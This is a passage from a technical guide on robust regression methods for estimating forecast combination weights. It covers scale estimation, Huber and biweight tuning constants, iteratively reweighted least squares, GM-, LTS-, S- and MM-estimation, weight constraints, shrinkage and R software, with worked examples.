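Half of all normal errors are smaller in size than 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1.4826 is 1/0.6745, so s estimates the standard deviation when the errors are normal. Outliers can make s arbitrarily large only if they make up at least half the record. Omitting the factor 1.4826, which is an easy mistake, turns a Huber constant of 1.345 into an effective 0.91 and lowers the efficiency under normal errors from 95% to 89%.

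Dawber, Salvati and colleagues (2020), in *Scale estimation and data-driven tuning constant selection for M-quantile regression*, distinguish this formula from a version that first subtracts the median residual. The two agree if the median residual is zero. The median may not be zero in a combination without an intercept, and the formula above then counts a steady bias as spread.

The MAD still depends on the fit that produced the residuals. At the least-squares fit to the shocked record, the MAD is 1.33, because the distorted weight makes the ordinary residuals large. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that takes the residuals from a median regression, which minimises absolute loss. In the example, this gives a MAD of 0.22.

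The MAD is imprecise in short records. With normal errors, its standard error is roughly 26% of its value for 20 periods and 18% for 40, compared with 16% and 11% for the standard deviation. The MAD also tends to be too small. A median regression on five forecasts typically fits five periods exactly, and in a record of 20 periods those five zero residuals alone lower the MAD by about 30%. Leaving them out before taking the median corrects most of this bias.

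### The S-estimate and joint estimation

An S-estimate finds the scale and a set of weights together. For any candidate weights, the scale s is the number that solves

(1/n) Σ ρ̃(rₜ/s) = 1/2,

where ρ̃ is the biweight loss divided by its maximum, so that no period can contribute more than 1. The S-estimate is the set of weights with the smallest s. Koller and Mächler give the biweight constant for this purpose as 1.548, which makes s agree with the standard deviation under normal errors and gives a breakdown point of one half.

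The S-estimate's weights are too imprecise to use. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses*, found that the S-estimate had an efficiency of about 30% in simulations with 500 observations and normal errors. Its scale is more useful, but tends to be too low in a short record because the method chooses weights to minimize it. With 20 periods and five forecasts, the five free weights need to fit only about ten periods well. Dividing the sum by n minus the number of weights, instead of by n, offsets part of the bias.

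Joint estimation solves for the scale and the final weights at once. Minimising Σρ(rₜ/s) over both does not work, since an enormous s makes every term nearly zero. Huber's solution, known as Proposal 2, adds a second equation:

Σ ψ(rₜ/s)² = (n − N) × 0.710,

where N is the number of weights and 0.710 is the average of ψ² under normal errors when k = 1.345. Because ψ² cannot exceed k² = 1.81, one shock adds a limited amount. The limit is less generous than the MAD's, though. In a long record the scale can grow without bound once outliers reach about 39% of periods, or 28% if they all pull the weight the same way. In a record of 20 that may be only six quarters.

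Maximum likelihood for the density corresponding to Huber's loss also estimates the scale jointly, but Dawber and colleagues reject it because it uses r·ψ(r), which has no upper limit. The table shows the results of applying each scale to the shocked record, with Huber's loss and k = 1.345.

| Scale | Value | Shocked residual in scale units | Weight on forecast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, updated with the fit | 2.04 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
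| MAD of least-squares residuals, not updated | 1.33 | 4.1 | 0.36 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.01 | 5.5 | 0.42 |
| Proposal 2 | 0.26 | 22 | 0.54 |
| S-estimate | 0.23 | 26 | 0.55 |
| MAD of median-regression residuals | 0.22 | 26 | 0.55 |

The last three rows are nearly the same, so avoiding the first three matters most. Researchers have long disagreed about which of the good scales is best. Huber preferred Proposal 2 for regression. Hampel and co-authors wrote in a 1986 book that an earlier simulation study had shown the MAD to be superior, but Dawber and colleagues found no direct comparison in that study. In their own simulations, the MAD (with the median subtracted) and a method based on Proposal 2 performed similarly, and they recommend the MAD because it is simpler.

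Joint estimation of the weights and scale with a redescending loss can fail when the data contain outliers. Miao and colleagues study a family of losses that runs from the Cauchy loss, at q = 1, towards squared loss as q grows. With the weights held fixed, the estimated scale grows without bound once the share of outliers exceeds 1/(2q), which is 50% at q = 1 but only 5% at q = 10. A different scale equation restores the 50% threshold, but they have not proved that it protects the weights and the scale together.

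### Where 1.345 and 4.685 come from

The usual constants are the ones that give 95% efficiency when the errors are normal. For Huber's loss, the formula for V in the previous section becomes, with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function,

efficiency = (2Φ(k) − 1)² / (2Φ(k) − 1 − 2kφ(k) + 2k²(1 − Φ(k))).

The efficiency is (E[ψ′])²/E[ψ²], which is 0.821²/0.710 = 0.95 at k = 1.345. Dawber and colleagues trace the constant to Holland and Welsch in 1977.

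For the biweight, Heritier, Cantoni and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Methods in Biostatistics*, derive the formula

efficiency = (M₀ − 6M₂/c² + 5M₄/c⁴)² / (M₂ − 4M₄/c² + 6M₆/c⁴ − 4M₈/c⁶ + M₁₀/c⁸),

where Mⱼ is the integral of zʲφ(z) from −c to c. For c near 4.685 the normal distribution has almost no mass outside these limits, so M₀ to M₁₀ are very close to the ordinary normal moments 1, 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945. Putting these in gives 0.758²/0.604 = 0.95.

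The 95% efficiency target is only a convention. The Python library statsmodels uses 4.685 as its default for the biweight and has a function that returns the constant for any chosen efficiency or breakdown point. The next table shows the effect of other choices. Its last two columns give V, the large-sample variance factor, when some errors come from a wider normal distribution and the scale is that of the ordinary errors.

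| Loss and constant | Efficiency, normal errors | V, 10% with standard deviation 3 | V, 25% with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber, 0.5 | 79% | 1.48 | 2.26 |
| Huber, 1.0 | 90% | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Huber, 1.345 | 95% | 1.30 | 2.31 |
| Huber, 2.0 | 99% | 1.32 | 2.78 |
| Biweight, 3.0 | 77% | 1.51 | 1.85 |
| Biweight, 4.0 | 91% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Biweight, 4.685 | 95% | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| Biweight, 6.0 | 98% | 1.28 | 1.72 |
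| Least squares | 100% | 1.80 | 25.75 |

Raising Huber's constant from 1.345 to 2 adds four points of efficiency under normal errors but increases variance by 20% when a quarter of the errors are outliers. Lowering it from 1.345 to 1 lowers efficiency under normal errors by five points and reduces variance by less than 5% in that extreme case. A biweight constant of 3 performs worse than 4.685 in every column.

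The table also shows how an error in the scale affects efficiency, because a scale that is too low has the same effect as a smaller constant. If the MAD is 26% too low, which is one standard error in a record of 20, Huber's constant is in effect 1.0 and the biweight's is 3.5. Efficiency falls to 90% for Huber's loss and to about 85% for the biweight. Huber's loss is therefore less sensitive to an error in the scale in a short record.

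### Letting the data choose the constant

Wang and co-authors proposed in 2007 to choose the tuning constant that minimises the estimated variance of the forecast weights. As Dawber and colleagues describe it, the method starts by fitting the regression with a constant of about 1.3 and dividing the residuals by the MAD. For each constant on a grid from 0.5 to 4, it then computes the square of the average ψ′, divided by the average ψ², which estimates 1/V. It refits the regression with the constant that gives the largest value, and repeats these steps until the choice stops changing. A chosen constant above 3 suggests that the data contain few outliers.

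This criterion is erratic in short records because the average of ψ′ is the share of residuals inside the threshold, which jumps whenever the threshold passes a residual. For the shocked record, with the median-regression fit and a MAD of 0.22, the criterion is 1.19 at k = 0.7, 0.75 at k = 1.0, 0.99 at k = 1.4 and 0.74 at k = 2.0. It selects 0.7 only because two residuals lie just inside that threshold. The jumps are smaller in a record of 30, but the problem remains.

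Setting the constant at a quantile of the residuals is simpler but can discard useful data. *M-Estimation in Censored Regression Model under Endogeneity* (2026) uses the 0.65 quantile for Huber's loss and the 0.85 quantile for the biweight. For normal errors without censoring, these quantiles are 0.39 and 1.04 standard deviations, so the biweight would ignore about 30% of good periods.

A forecaster can choose the tuning constant by validation, comparing the forecasts that each candidate value produces. With 40 quarters, the forecaster might estimate the weights on the first 20, forecast quarter 21, add that quarter to the sample, forecast quarter 22, and so on, repeating this for each candidate. The forecasts should be scored with a robust measure, such as the mean absolute error, so that one shock in the validation quarters does not determine the choice of constant as it can determine least-squares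 weights. Scoring each candidate by its own loss does not work, because a smaller k makes Huber's loss smaller for every large residual.

Choosing the tuning constant by validation is sound in principle, but 20 forecasts are too few for it. With mild contamination, Huber constants from 1 to 2 differ by less than 3% in the variance of the weights, and that variance is only part of the forecast error, so their ranking would mostly reflect chance.

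### Thresholds that grow with the sample

A fixed constant has a drawback when the errors are skewed, because the estimated weights can then settle on the wrong values however long the record. Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, address this by letting the threshold τ, in raw units, grow with the sample. If the errors have a finite variance, their bound on the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. A larger τ gives outliers more pull, but a longer record can absorb it. Their practical rule is

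τ = c × σ̂ × √(n/log n),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the variable being explained and cross-validation picks c from a few values such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The square root is 2.6 for 20 periods, 3.3 for 40 and 8.2 for 400. Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, likewise conclude that estimating a mean requires a threshold tuned to the sample size and the moments of the noise.

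In simulations with 100 observations and five regressors, Sun and colleagues' method matched least squares under normal errors, with an average error in the coefficients of 0.566 against 0.567. Under log-normal errors, which are heavily skewed, its average error was less than half that of least squares, at 3.92 against 8.53. The comparison did not include Huber's loss with a fixed constant, so it does not show how much the growing threshold contributed.

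When combining forecasts, the weak point of the rule is σ̂, a plain standard deviation that an outlier inflates. In the record with the shock, the three values of c give thresholds of 1.7, 3.3 and 5.0 and weights of 0.38, 0.17 and 0.00, the last of which is the least-squares weight.

Miao and colleagues tested a later version, the "tuning-free" Huber method of Wang and co-authors (2021), on 500 observations. With Student-t errors with 1.4 degrees of freedom, its mean squared error was 0.086, against 0.010 for Huber's loss with a tuning constant of 1.345 and a MAD scale. With Laplace errors it did no better than least squares. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the method's threshold, which rises with n and so moves the method closer to least squares. All these error distributions were symmetric, so the method lost accuracy by correcting for a bias that was absent, and the results might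 differ with skewed errors.

Recent papers do not agree on a rule. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents 1.345 with a MAD scale as the conventional choice. In *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression*, Kim, Loh and Basu (2026) write that they know of no practical rule for the best threshold, because it depends on the unknown scale of the errors. They set it to 0.5 for every method in their main comparison and leave joint estimation of the scale to future research. *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) instead uses a current estimate of the noise level in each Huber fit. The last two papers study regressions with very many variables. With a few forecasts and 20 to 40 periods, the fixed constants and a MAD from a resistant fit seem the best choice, because there is too little data to distinguish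 well between nearby constants.

### Changing volatility

Using one scale for the whole record assumes that errors are about equally large throughout. Suppose that 30 calm quarters have errors with standard deviation 0.5 and 10 turbulent ones have errors with standard deviation 2. The MAD is then about 0.64, and Huber's threshold is 0.86. Two thirds of the turbulent errors exceed this threshold, compared with 9% of the calm ones, even though errors of that size are ordinary in turbulent quarters. The biweight gives zero weight to about one turbulent quarter in seven.

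Some discounting is desirable because noisier quarters are less informative about the combination weights. If the best combination weights are the same in calm and turbulent periods and the forecasts differ by similar amounts, weighted least squares with known variances would give a turbulent quarter one sixteenth of the weight of a calm one. V is 0.33 for this method, 0.51 for Huber's loss with a single scale and 1.19 for ordinary least squares. Huber's loss therefore gives most of the benefit without a model of the volatility. *Subscedastic weighted least squares estimates* (2024) gives the related general result that, for normal errors with unequal variances, the large-sample variance of Huber's estimate is at most a constant times that of a practicable weighted least squares estimate.

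The single scale does harm when turbulent quarters are informative. Forecasters often disagree more in a crisis, and if their differences were also four times as large, each turbulent quarter would be as informative about the weights as a calm one. A different forecaster may also be more accurate in turbulent times. Discounting those quarters then produces weights that suit calm years but would still be used in the next crisis.

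A rolling scale replaces s with sₜ, for example the MAD of the residuals over the latest 12 quarters. Minimising Σρ(rₜ/sₜ) divides each quarter's influence by sₜ and also moves the threshold, so it acts like weighted least squares with protection against outliers. V in the example is then about 0.34. Multiplying each term by sₜ² instead moves only the threshold and gives the turbulent quarters their full least-squares influence. This raises V to about 1.25, worse than with a single scale, but it suits a forecaster who thinks the turbulent quarters hold the relevant evidence.

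In either version, the scale can adapt to the outliers themselves. A 12-quarter MAD barely moves until about six quarters are turbulent, so errors in the first year or more of a volatile period count as outliers. The MAD then rises, and it would rise in the same way if the six large errors came from a forecasting model that had stopped working. It also stays high after the turbulence ends, so a real outlier can go undetected.

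A 12-quarter MAD is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 34% under normal errors. In the first version, a scale that is 34% too low makes a quarter count 2.3 times as much as it should, so a few quiet quarters can dominate the weights. A longer window reduces this risk but reacts more slowly. A floor of, say, half the full-sample scale also reduces it, by limiting any quarter to four times the weight it would have under a single scale.

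## Computing robust weights step by step

Iteratively reweighted least squares is the usual way to solve the estimating equation for a robust loss. It starts from a guess at the combination weights and repeats a weighted regression until the combination weights stop changing.

### The algorithm

1. Start with a set of combination weights, for example the ones that minimise absolute loss.
2. Compute the residual r of every past period.
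3. Compute the scale s, for example the MAD of those residuals.
4. Give each period the weight v = ψ(r/s)/(r/s).
5. Run a weighted least-squares regression, w = (F′VF)⁻¹F′Vy, where V is a diagonal matrix of the period weights. With two forecasts and weights that sum to one, this is a = Σvxd/Σvx².
6. Return to step 2 with the new combination weights, and stop when they no longer change.

By default, R's rlm function stops when the residuals change by less than a tolerance of 0.0001, or after 20 rounds (R Documentation, *Robust Fitting of Linear Models*). For combination weights, a change below 0.001 is small enough, because their sampling error is far larger.

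With the scale held fixed, no round can raise the total loss. Step 5 replaces each period's loss with a parabola that touches the true loss at the current residual and lies on or above it elsewhere. The regression minimises the sum of the parabolas, so the true total falls at least as much as that sum does. This works for any loss whose period weight never rises as the residual grows in size, including all the losses discussed here. With a redescending loss, though, the starting point determines which local minimum the algorithm reaches, and the algorithm can fail outright. In the shocked record, at a = −1, the biweight gives every period zero weight, so step 5 becomes 0/0.

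### The example with the shock

The minimum of absolute loss is easy to find by hand when there is only one weight. Each period implies a weight d/x, and the estimate is the median of these eight values, with each value counted |x| times. In the shocked record the counts add up to 12. The values up to 0.50 account for exactly half of this total and the next value is 0.55, so every a from 0.50 to 0.55 minimizes the loss. The midpoint, 0.525, is a reasonable starting value.

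At 0.525 the median absolute residual is 0.15, so the scale is s = 1.4826 × 0.15 = 0.222. With s held fixed, Huber's loss reduces the weight of residuals larger than 1.345 × 0.222 = 0.299 in absolute value, and the biweight gives zero weight to those larger than 4.685 × 0.222 = 1.04.

| Period | Residual at a = 0.525 | Huber weight, first round | Huber weight, final | Biweight weight, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
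| 1 | 0.275 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −0.050 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | −0.050 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | −0.125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −0.175 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 8, with the shock | 5.750 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With Huber's loss, the first weighted regression has Σvxd = 8.50 and Σvx² = 15.63, so a = 0.544. The next two rounds give 0.549 and 0.550, and the estimate settles at 0.55. The biweight estimate moves from 0.525 to 0.579, 0.585 and finally 0.586. The least-squares estimate was 0.00.

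At Huber's solution, the residuals of periods 7 and 8 both exceed the threshold, so they have the same maximum influence on the weight, in opposite directions. These influences cancel, so the Huber weight of 0.55 equals the least-squares weight for the other six periods.

For this record, a poor starting estimate does not affect the final result much if the scale is updated. When rlm starts from least squares, its default, and recomputes the MAD in every round, the estimates are 0.00, 0.33, 0.48, 0.53 and then 0.55. With the scale fixed at its least-squares value, the estimate was 0.36.

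### A wild forecast

Now suppose that period 8 has its true value again, but forecast 1 was 20 units too high in period 3. Then x in period 3 is 22 instead of 2, and d is still 1.0. Least squares gives a = 10/16 = 0.625 without period 3 and a = 32/500 = 0.064 with it.

Absolute loss does no better. The wild period implies a weight of 1.0/22 = 0.045 and counts 22 times in the weighted median, while the other seven periods count 10 times in total. The estimate is therefore 0.045, whatever weights the other periods imply.

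With Huber's loss, the algorithm ends at exactly the least-squares combining weight, 0.064, from either starting value. That weight fits the outlying period quite well and the ordinary ones badly, so the MAD at the least-squares fit is 1.02 and Huber's threshold is 1.37. The largest residual is 1.27, so every period is inside the threshold and gets a weight of 1, and the next step gives the least-squares answer again.

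The biweight can give the wild period zero weight, but it also fails from this start because it computes its weights from residuals that the wild period has already distorted. With a scale of 1.02, it gives zero weight only to residuals beyond 4.8. No residual is that large, and the estimate settles at 0.062. Correcting the scale to s = 0.222 is not enough. From the same start, the wild period has a residual of only 0.41 and keeps most of its weight, while periods 7 and 8, which are good, lie beyond the cutoff of 1.04 and get zero weight. The next fit passes even closer to the wild period, and the estimate settles at 0.048.

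Deleting the periods with the largest least-squares residuals has the same flaw. Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen (2026), in *Least Trimmed Squares*, note that econometricians have long deleted such periods or added dummy variables for them. They point out that this is not robust in general because outliers can bias the first fit. Here the rule removes period 7, an ordinary period, and the estimate moves from 0.064 to 0.059.

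### Weights on extreme forecasts

One remedy is to limit the pull of any period whose regressors are extreme. Methods of this kind are called generalised M-estimation, or GM-estimation. Write g(x) for a leverage weight that equals 1 for ordinary values of x and falls as x becomes extreme. Mallows proposed solving

Σ g(xₜ) ψ(rₜ/s) xₜ = 0,

and Schweppe proposed

Σ g(xₜ) ψ(rₜ/(g(xₜ)s)) xₜ = 0.

For the example, a simple choice is g(x) = 2.99/|x| when |x| exceeds 2.99, and 1 otherwise. The cutoff is 1.345 times the MAD of the x values, and the MAD is 2.22. The wild period gets g = 0.14, which reduces its largest possible pull from 22k to 3k, compared with 10k for the other seven periods together. Minimising absolute loss with these leverage weights gives an estimate of 0.55. Starting from that estimate, solving Mallows' equation with Huber's loss and a scale of 0.26 gives 0.56.

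Masking can occur here too. If the root mean square of x, 7.9, replaced the MAD, the cutoff would be 10.6 and the wild period would have a maximum pull of 10.6k, still enough to outweigh the rest.

Mallows' version discounts a period for having an extreme x even when the outcome fits. The good leverage point from the first section (x = 8, d = 4.8) gets a leverage weight g of 0.37, and with normal errors this makes the variance of the estimated combination weight about 25% higher than if the period counted in full. Schweppe's version avoids most of this loss by also dividing the residual by g. A period with g = 0.37 then keeps its full influence as long as its residual is within 0.37 × 1.345 = 0.50 scale units. Periods in which forecasters disagreed sharply carry most of the information about whom to trust, so Schweppe's version seems the better choice for combining forecasts.

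Both versions weaken as the number of forecasts grows. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, gives an upper limit of 1/(p + 1) on the breakdown point of the GM-estimators then in use, where p is the number of coefficients. Five forecasts with weights that sum to one leave four free coefficients, so the limit is 20% of the periods. Rousseeuw also tested the estimators beyond the limit, on 30 good points around a line with slope 1 and 20 bad points in a distant cluster. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method and both GM-estimators gave virtually the same line. Rousseeuw's own method, which minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum, gave a slope of 0.97. Most forecast records contain less than 40% bad periods, but in a short record, a few quarters in which one forecaster's model went wrong in the same way could come close to 20%.

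### Starting from a resistant fit

The alternative is to start from an estimate that the bad periods cannot influence, and then use a redescending loss. Of the two usual starting estimates, least trimmed squares (LTS) is easier to understand. The forecaster chooses a number of periods, h, and LTS finds the h periods that least squares can fit with the smallest sum of squared residuals, ignoring the rest.

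With h = 7 in the example, there are eight choices of which period to leave out. Leaving out period 3 gives the smallest sum, 0.15, and the next best choice, leaving out period 7, gives 3.72. The LTS estimate is therefore 0.625. A smaller h protects against more bad periods but discards more good ones. With h = 5 there are 56 choices, and the best one keeps periods 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 and gives an estimate of 0.67.

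Longer records have too many subsets to try them all, so the usual algorithm, fast-LTS, fits a trial set of weights, keeps the h periods with the smallest residuals, refits and repeats. This also goes wrong when it starts from least squares. It drops period 7 and refits, but period 7 still has the largest residual, so the algorithm stops at 0.059. It needs to run from many starts and keep the result with the smallest sum of squared residuals over the h periods.

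The other common starting point is the S-estimate, which the previous section used for its scale. *Nonsingular subsampling for S-estimators with categorical predictors* (2012) gives a simple algorithm for computing it in small problems. For every subset of p periods, the algorithm finds the weights that fit those periods exactly and improves them by reweighting, then it keeps the result with the smallest scale. With one free weight, each period is a subset, so the wild record has eight candidates.

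| Period fitted exactly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = d/x | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Scale of the residuals | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The candidate from the wild period has by far the largest scale. Reweighting barely changes the best candidate, 0.65, and the S-estimate is 0.651.

With 40 quarters and four free weights there are 91,390 subsets, which a computer can still handle, but a random sample of them is enough. If a share ε of the periods is bad, a subset of p periods is clean with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵖ, and the number of subsets needed to find at least one clean one with probability 1 − α is

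log α / log(1 − (1 − ε)ᵖ).

With 20% bad periods and four weights, 9 random subsamples give a 99% chance that at least one contains no bad periods. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006), in *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates*, report that 20 weights require 398 subsamples and 50 weights require more than 322,000. They reduce the number by applying a few reweighting steps to every candidate before comparing scales, and they prove that such a step never raises the scale.

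Even this search can settle on the wrong local minimum. In their simulations with 400 observations, 36 coefficients and 10% high-leverage outliers, the version with one improvement step used 540 subsets. The true slope was zero. The search ended near the outliers in 58% of samples when they lay along a line of slope 1.0, but in none when that slope was 1.4 or more. Extreme outliers are thus easier to avoid than moderate ones. With four weights instead of 36, a forecaster can use many more subsets than the formula requires, because even thousands take almost no computing time.

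LTS is even less precise than the S-estimate. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai put its large-sample efficiency at 7.1% with normal errors and the highest breakdown point, compared with 28.7% for the S-estimate, so neither should be the final estimate.

### MM-estimation

Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, combined the protection of a resistant start with the precision of an M-estimator. The MM-estimate has three stages:

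1. Compute a resistant fit, usually the S-estimate.
2. Compute the scale of its residuals, and hold it fixed from then on.
3. Run iteratively reweighted least squares from the resistant fit, with a redescending loss and a larger tuning constant, such as the biweight with c = 4.685.

In the record with the wild period, the S-estimate is 0.651 and the scale is 0.213. The biweight gives zero weight to residuals larger than 1.00 in absolute value, so period 3, with a residual of about −13, gets no weight. The other seven periods get weights between 0.90 and 1.00. The estimate moves to 0.626, almost exactly the least-squares estimate without period 3.

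The last stage cannot go back to fitting the wild period. With the biweight loss divided by its maximum, as in the S-estimate, the total loss at the resistant fit is half the number of periods, here 4. A larger tuning constant never increases the loss of any residual, so the last stage starts at 4 or below, in fact at 1.46. No round raises the total, and it ends at 1.44. The false solution near 0.048 has a total of 5.6, so the last stage cannot reach it. This argument depends on holding the scale fixed, because a larger scale would lower the total at the false solution.

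| Method | Shock in period 8 | Wild forecast in period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Absolute loss | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Huber | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Biweight from least squares, scale updated | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| GM-estimate, Mallows | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LTS, leaving out one period | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| S-estimate | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| MM-estimate | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Least squares without the bad period | 0.59 | 0.63 |

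MM-estimation combines a breakdown point of one half with high efficiency, but in practice it protects against outliers less than that breakdown point suggests. Outliers that are not extreme enough to be rejected cause a bias that grows with the tuning constant, so *Robust Linear Regression* recommends a biweight constant of 3.44, with an efficiency of 85%, instead of 4.685. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) reports small numerical experiments in which a nominal efficiency of 87% already led to very low breakdown and estimates similar to those from least squares. A forecaster can check for this problem by comparing the combination weights from the two constants, and by comparing the MM-estimate with its starting estimate. If either comparison shows a large difference, a few periods with moderately large errors are determining the result.

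The final period weights can also help identify outliers. *Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates* (Christidis and Salibián-Barrera, 2026) uses weights near zero to detect them, and a forecaster can then look for their causes in the plot of individual errors.

### Imposing constraints

The subtraction that makes two weights sum to one works for any number of forecasts. Choose one as the base, say f_N, and subtract it from everything:

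y − f_N = w₁(f₁ − f_N) + … + w_{N−1}(f_{N−1} − f_N) + e.

The forecaster can fit this regression without an intercept by any robust method, then set w_N to one minus the sum of the other weights. If the actual value is 2.0 and the three forecasts are 1.5, 2.4 and 1.8, subtracting the third forecast gives 0.2 on the left side of the regression and −0.3 and 0.6 on the right. The choice of base forecast does not change an M-estimate, because the same combination weights give the same residuals. It can change a GM-estimate if the forecaster computes the leverage weights separately for each difference. Using a distance that treats all the differences jointly avoids this.

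The constraint can also enter at step 5 of the algorithm. Zou and colleagues give the formula that turns unrestricted least-squares weights into ones that sum to one. With F′VF in place of F′F it applies to each reweighted round:

w* = w − ((Σwᵢ − 1)/(1′(F′VF)⁻¹1)) (F′VF)⁻¹1,

where 1 is a column of ones. The correction takes the excess of the sum over one and spreads it over the forecasts, mostly onto those whose weights the record determines least precisely.

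With non-negative weights and Huber's loss, the numerical problem is a quadratic programme, meaning a quadratic function to minimise under linear constraints, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Split each residual into a small part u and an excess p − q, and choose the combination weights and all the parts to minimise

½ Σ uₜ² + ks Σ (pₜ + qₜ)

subject to yₜ − Σwᵢfᵢₜ = uₜ + pₜ − qₜ, with pₜ, qₜ and wᵢ all at least zero and Σwᵢ = 1. The excess p − q is the shift γ from the section on loss functions.

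OSQP's *Huber fitting* gives this programme without the constraints on the weights, which can be added as linear rows. It uses a threshold of 1, so the forecaster must first divide the actual values and the forecasts by ks. The scale s must come from an earlier fit, such as the S-estimate.

With two forecasts and a convex loss, if the unconstrained weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the constrained weight is the nearest end of that range. With three or more forecasts, setting negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest does not give the best non-negative weights, because the method chose the other weights to fit best in combination with the negative ones. A redescending loss requires constrained weighted least squares at step 5 of every round, and its starting values need the same care as in the unconstrained case.

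### Similar forecasts and short records

When forecasts are nearly collinear, meaning that one is almost a weighted sum of the others, a robust loss can make the estimated combination weights even less stable than least squares does. Forecasters who usually agree differ in only a few periods. Those periods contain nearly all the information that separates the forecasters, and they are also the most likely to be downweighted. Anyone combining such forecasts should therefore check how much of the variation in the forecast differences remains after the final period weights are applied.

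Too many forecasts also weaken the protection against outliers. With n periods and p free weights, the highest possible breakdown point for any regression method of this family is ([(n − p)/2] + 1)/n, where the square brackets mean rounding down. For 20 periods this is 45% with four weights, 30% with ten and 15% with sixteen. The S-estimate fails earlier, because ten free weights can fit ten of the 20 periods exactly, which makes the scale zero and the fit meaningless. Koller and Stahel (2011), in *Sharpening Wald-type inference in robust regression for small samples*, count a data set as small when it has fewer than five observations per coefficient. By that standard, 20 quarters support four free weights and 40 support eight, or fewer if the forecasts are collinear.

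Shrinkage towards equal weights is probably the most useful remedy, because it keeps all the forecasts. With two forecasts, add the penalty ½λ(a − 0.5)² to the total loss. Least squares then gives

a = (Σxd + λ/2)/(Σx² + λ),

as if the record contained extra periods in which the two forecasts did equally well. Take λ = 20, the same as Σx² in the clean record. The clean estimate moves from 0.60 to 0.55, halfway to equal weights. With the shock, penalised least squares gives 0.25, while penalised Huber with s = 0.222 gives 0.52. Shrinkage halves the damage done by an outlier but does not replace a robust loss.

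*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) points out that when weights are non-negative and sum to one, an ordinary ridge penalty (the sum of squared weights) already shrinks them towards equality, while a lasso penalty (the sum of absolute weights) has no effect because that sum is always one. In *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022), the weights also approach equality as the ridge penalty grows.

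Robust versions of these penalties exist for general regressions. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) describes MM-Ridge, which Maronna introduced in 2011, and adds an MM-Lasso that can set coefficients to zero. Applied directly to forecasts, both shrink the weights towards zero, which is the wrong target. Using either method to regress y − f̄ on the deviations fᵢ − f̄, where f̄ is the average forecast, shrinks them towards equal weights instead. If the fitted coefficients are δᵢ with mean δ̄, the combination weights are 1/N + δᵢ − δ̄. They sum to one and are equal when all the coefficients are zero.

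Another option is to estimate fewer numbers. For a large pool of forecasts, Wang and colleagues suggest clustering them or combining them through principal components, a few weighted sums that capture most of their common movement. For a short history, they recommend the simple average or weights that ignore the correlations between errors. Weights that ignore correlations are easy to make robust by making each one proportional to the inverse of the forecast's squared MAD. In the example, the median absolute errors are 0.6 for forecast 1 and 0.9 for forecast 2, which gives forecast 1 a weight of 0.69 with or without the shock. Using mean squared errors instead gives 0.69 without the shock and 0.37 with it. However, the method cannot exploit errors that offset each other.

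Regression-based schemes need a reasonably long and informative history even with a regularisation penalty, according to *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026).

### Software

In R, `rlm` fits Huber, Hampel and biweight losses. It starts from least squares, which is suitable for Huber's loss when only the outcomes may contain outliers. For the biweight, `method = "MM"` starts from an S-estimate and holds the scale fixed. The `lmrob` function in the `robustbase` package fits MM-estimates by default and draws subsets with Salibian-Barrera and Yohai's algorithm. R Documentation's *MM-type Estimators for Linear Regression* strongly recommends the setting "KS2014", which follows Koller and Stahel's work on small samples, for routine use. However, a comment in its examples says that this setting fails on a data set of stars. For two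 forecasts with weights that sum to one, the call is `lmrob(d ~ 0 + x, setting = "KS2014")`.

For constrained weights, the restriktor package takes an rlm fit and re-estimates it under linear equalities and inequalities, currently only for the biweight. The constraints can be given as a matrix, according to R Documentation's *Estimating linear regression models with (in)equality restrictions*. For combination weights in a fit without an intercept, the first row of this matrix is all ones with a right-hand side of 1, marked as an equality, and the remaining rows form an identity matrix with right-hand sides of 0. For Huber's loss, the CVXR package accepts the problem in nearly its mathematical form. The threshold M in Fu and Narasimhan's *Huber Regression* is in raw units, so it should be set to ks.

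The comb_LAD function in the ForecastComb package estimates combination weights by minimizing absolute loss. R Documentation's *Least Absolute Deviation Forecast Combination* describes it as more robust to outliers than least squares. This is true for shocks to the outcome but not for extreme forecasts. Software for GM-estimates is harder to find. The survey-statistics functions in *svyreg huberM* fit both Mallows' and Schweppe's versions, but the user has to supply the leverage weights.

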